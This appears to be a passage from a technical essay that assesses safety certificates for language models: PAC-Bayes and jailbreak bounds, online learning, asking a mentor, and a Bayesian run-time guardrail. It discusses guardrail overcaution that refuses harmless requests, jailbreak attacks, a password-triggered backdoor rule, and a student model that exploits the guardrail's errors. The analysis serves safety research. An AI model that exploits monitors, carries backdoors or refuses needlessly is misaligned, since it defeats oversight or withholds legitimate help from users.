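$$\frac1\alpha\left[\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\right]$$

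where $\hat R$ is the average distance on the training prompts, $\pi$ and $\rho$ are the prior and posterior over models, and $n$ is the number of prompts. The factor $1/\alpha$ is the ratio $M$ again, because restricting attention to harmful prompts makes them $1/\alpha$ times likelier.

Su and colleagues estimate that the square-root term is below 1 and call the bound non-vacuous. But that term is multiplied by $1/\alpha$, which is 500 if $\alpha$ is 0.2%, an estimate they cite but consider far too low. Using their assumptions of ten billion prompts and a KL equal to the number of parameters, the square-root term for a billion-parameter model is 0.22, and multiplying by 500 gives a bound of 112. For a million-parameter model, the bound is 3.5. The distance cannot exceed 1, so both bounds are vacuous for harmful prompts unless $\alpha$ is much larger than 0.2%.

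The KL estimate has a more basic flaw, which is that it sets the prior's variance for each weight from that weight's size after training, but a PAC-Bayes prior must not depend on the training sample. The posterior also has to add noise with a standard deviation of about 71% of each weight's size. A language model with that much noise would probably write nonsense, so $\hat R$ would not be small.

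The jailbreak theorem doesn't use the PAC-Bayes bound at all. It treats the model's output for a harmful concept as a point in the space of all probability distributions over a fixed set of harmful and safe texts. A jailbreak succeeds if the total probability of harmful texts reaches a threshold $p$. The theorem assumes that alignment training leaves the harmful texts in the model's range and that an attacker can move the output a distance $\epsilon$ towards harm. The probability that training produces a model open to a jailbreak is then at least

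$$1-\gamma_s\,(1-\Phi(a_\epsilon))$$

$1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)$ approximates the share of the space that is safe from the attacker. $\gamma_s$ is the largest factor by which training raises the density at any point in that safe region, relative to uniform sampling.

With ten harmful texts, ten safe ones and a threshold of 1%, a point chosen at random has less than one chance in $10^{15}$ of being in the safe region, even before an attack. But alignment training is meant to avoid a random point. If training always put the model in the safe region, $\gamma_s$ would be at least the reciprocal of that region's share of the space, and the lower limit would fall to zero. The theorem shows that jailbreaks are likely unless alignment concentrates the model's outputs strongly on safe texts, but it doesn't prove that alignment cannot do this.

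The paper's experiments are better evidence that jailbreaks are hard to remove. Su and colleagues changed the reference model in the RLHF penalty so that it receives a safety reminder with each harmful prompt. On one benchmark, the average success rate across eleven kinds of attack fell from 42% to 37%.

### Guarantees when inputs keep changing

Online learning does not assume a fixed distribution. The learner receives one request at a time, makes a decision and then sees the correct answer. An adversary may choose the requests.

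The simplest guarantee comes from majority voting. The learner starts with a list of candidate rules that includes the correct one, follows the majority on each request, and then deletes every rule that was wrong. Each time the majority is wrong, this removes at least half of the remaining rules, so a learner that starts with a million rules makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many requests arrive or what they are. If the candidates are all models with 5,000-bit descriptions, the limit is 5,000 mistakes.

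If no candidate is always right, the comparison is with the best one. The learner's extra mistakes over that candidate are called its regret. For $N$ candidates and $T$ requests, a standard randomized method keeps the expected regret below

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\ln N}$$

With a million candidates and ten million requests, this is about 8,300 extra mistakes, or 0.08% of requests.

These guarantees limit how many mistakes happen but not when they happen. All 5,000 could come in the first 5,000 requests. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* notes that one of them might fall on a pivotal decision, so online bounds are a poor fit for the high-stakes failures discussed in the previous section.

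The same essay considers active learning, in which the learner asks for the correct answer on inputs where the candidate rules disagree. Good questions can halve the list of candidates each time, without any mistakes in deployment. But if each wrong candidate differs from the correct rule on just one input of its own, no question removes more than one of them. "Refuse every weapons request except the one that contains this password" is such a candidate, and ruling out a million possible passwords could take a million questions.

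The majority-vote guarantee fails as soon as the weak feedback contains an error. If the smaller model mistakenly marks one coded weapons request "answer", the learner permanently deletes the correct rule. The regret bound tolerates such errors better, but it compares the learner with the candidate that agrees most often with the supervisor, which may not be the correct rule.

### Asking a mentor

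Ordinary regret bounds assume that a learner can recover from every mistake. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure performance by the probability that an agent avoids catastrophe over the whole sequence, rather than by the number of mistakes. At each step the agent either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

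They first prove that, in general, an agent must keep asking the mentor questions at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. Under further conditions, both the regret and the rate of questions go to zero as the sequence gets longer. One condition is that the mentor's rule comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary online setting. A weaker condition on the class is enough if no set of inputs is ever more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a fixed uniform distribution. This is the earlier ratio condition with $M=1/\sigma$.

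The guarantee also requires what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, which means that the mentor's action in one situation must be almost as safe in a similar one. This is reasonable for a robot that moves a few centimetres, but less reasonable for requests, where changing one chemical name can turn a request for a school experiment into a request for a weapons recipe. The condition could still hold in a representation that puts those two requests far apart.

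Usefully, the agent never has to observe whether harm occurred, but it only learns to be as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe at each step, it has only a 37% chance of completing a million steps without one, and an agent with zero regret does no better. If the smaller model is the mentor and answers every coded weapons request, the agent can answer them all too and still have zero regret. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), also covers the total amount of irreversible damage, but it still uses the mentor as the standard.

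### Can hardness make alignment unpredictable?

The Littlestone dimension of a class is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some rule in the class is always right. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) base an argument on the difficulty of computing it in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*. They treat a language model's response as a sequence of online predictions and the set of safe responses as the class to learn. The dimension of that class is then the lowest mistake bound the model could have.

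Earlier work in complexity theory showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the dimension to within a constant factor, given a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that people who can only prompt the model and check which tokens belong to safe responses can't predict how many mistakes it will make. They argue that this also protects the model, because attackers face the same difficulty and so can't predictably break its alignment.

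The hardness result is correct, but it has little bearing on a certificate. It rules out a fast procedure that takes any class and returns a nearly exact dimension. A safety guarantee needs only an upper limit, and the majority-vote argument gives one that is easy to compute, since it shows that the dimension of a class with $N$ members is at most $\log_2N$. For a million safe responses, the company might be unable to tell whether the dimension is 10 or 19, but it would know that the dimension is at most 19. It can also estimate an ordinary error rate from a labelled sample without knowing the dimension.

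Attackers can also succeed without the dimension. They need only one prompt that works, and the attacks Su and colleagues tested often found one. Spelda and Stritecky accept that attacks remain possible, and a false hint in one of their own prompts produced a wrong answer.

Their demonstration uses a few prompts about the Littlestone dimension itself. They treat the 13 tokens of a preferred answer as a mistake bound of 13. But a class with only one response has dimension zero, and a dimension of 13 requires at least 8,192 responses. The examples show that a model is easier to steer towards an answer if its prompt includes a document with that answer, but they don't show that hardness made the model's answers to the other prompts unpredictable.

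### Bounding harm at run time

Developers can check each action before a model takes it, instead of certifying the model for all future inputs. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action against several theories of how the world works and rejects it if at least one sufficiently plausible theory implies that it is too dangerous.

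Each theory starts with a prior probability. The guardrail updates these probabilities as data arrive, then ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Write $\tau^*$ for the true theory, $P(\tau^*)$ for its prior and $\mathcal I^\alpha$ for the theories kept. If $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time and for every context $x$,

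$$\Pr[\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*]\le\max_{\tau\in\mathcal I^\alpha}\Pr[\text{harm}\mid x,\tau]$$

The context includes the action under consideration. The proof uses the fact that when the true theory generates the data, the chance that its posterior probability ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. As long as that doesn't happen, its posterior probability stays above $\alpha$, so the guardrail keeps it. Unlike nearly every certificate so far, this one doesn't require the data to be independent or come from a fixed distribution.

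Suppose the company considers three theories about a new kind of coded request and sets $\alpha$ to 5%.

| Theory | Probability after the data | Chance that answering causes harm | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 90% | 0.1% | yes |
| Mostly weapons requests | 9% | 60% | yes |
| Almost all weapons requests | 1% | 95% | no |

The average chance of harm is about 6%, but the guardrail uses the second theory's 60% and blocks the action. If each theory had a prior of one third, this limit on harm holds with just under 85% confidence.

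The guarantee requires a very small $\alpha$ when the true theory is complex. If a theory's prior probability halves with each bit needed to describe it, and the true theory takes 5,000 bits, $\alpha$ must be below about $10^{-1506}$ for 95% confidence. The guardrail would then have to consider theories with almost no support, and under some of them nearly any answer would look harmful.

Bengio and colleagues saw this overcaution in a small simulation with 1,024 theories, in which an agent chose among ten actions and too high a reward caused an explosion. The guardrail prevented most explosions when $\alpha$ was low, but it rejected almost every action. At a moderate $\alpha$, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories. At a high $\alpha$, it usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing harm.

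### Can weak feedback support a run-time bound?

The theorem requires the true theory to be on the list with a positive prior, exact probabilities for all the theories, and data that carry information about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave the construction of such data to future work, and weak labels are a doubtful source. The paper compares a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when someone records it. While the records are correct, both theories predict the same data, so the data favour neither. Once the records contain a mistake, the data favour the theory about records, just as they favoured the human simulator over the direct translator.

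A few systematic labeling mistakes can make the guardrail discard the correct theory of harm. Suppose that, under the correct theory, each label independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the supervisor marks ten coded weapons requests as harmless. Each of those labels is about 100 times more likely under a rival theory that the requests are harmless. Together, the ten labels shift the odds against the correct theory by a factor of about $10^{20}$.

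The remedy is to include a theory that describes the supervisor as well as the harm. If a theory includes the fact that the supervisor can't read the code, the ten labels aren't evidence against it. This changes the outcome in the two worlds from earlier, where coded requests are either weapons recipes or harmless puzzles and all the available data are the same. If each world has a prior of one half, the data leave both at one half. With $\alpha$ at 2%, the guardrail keeps both and refuses every coded request. This is safe in either world, but in the harmless one the guardrail refuses 10% of all requests unnecessarily.

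Weak feedback can therefore support a run-time bound if someone can describe how the supervisor might be wrong. That is easier than knowing where it is wrong, but the description would omit any blind spot that nobody thought of.

A practical guardrail would also have to estimate the probabilities with a neural network, because calculating them exactly is far too slow. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in that network. If the company trained its student to get answers past the guardrail, the student could exploit the network's errors, just as a policy exploits a reward model that overrates emoji.
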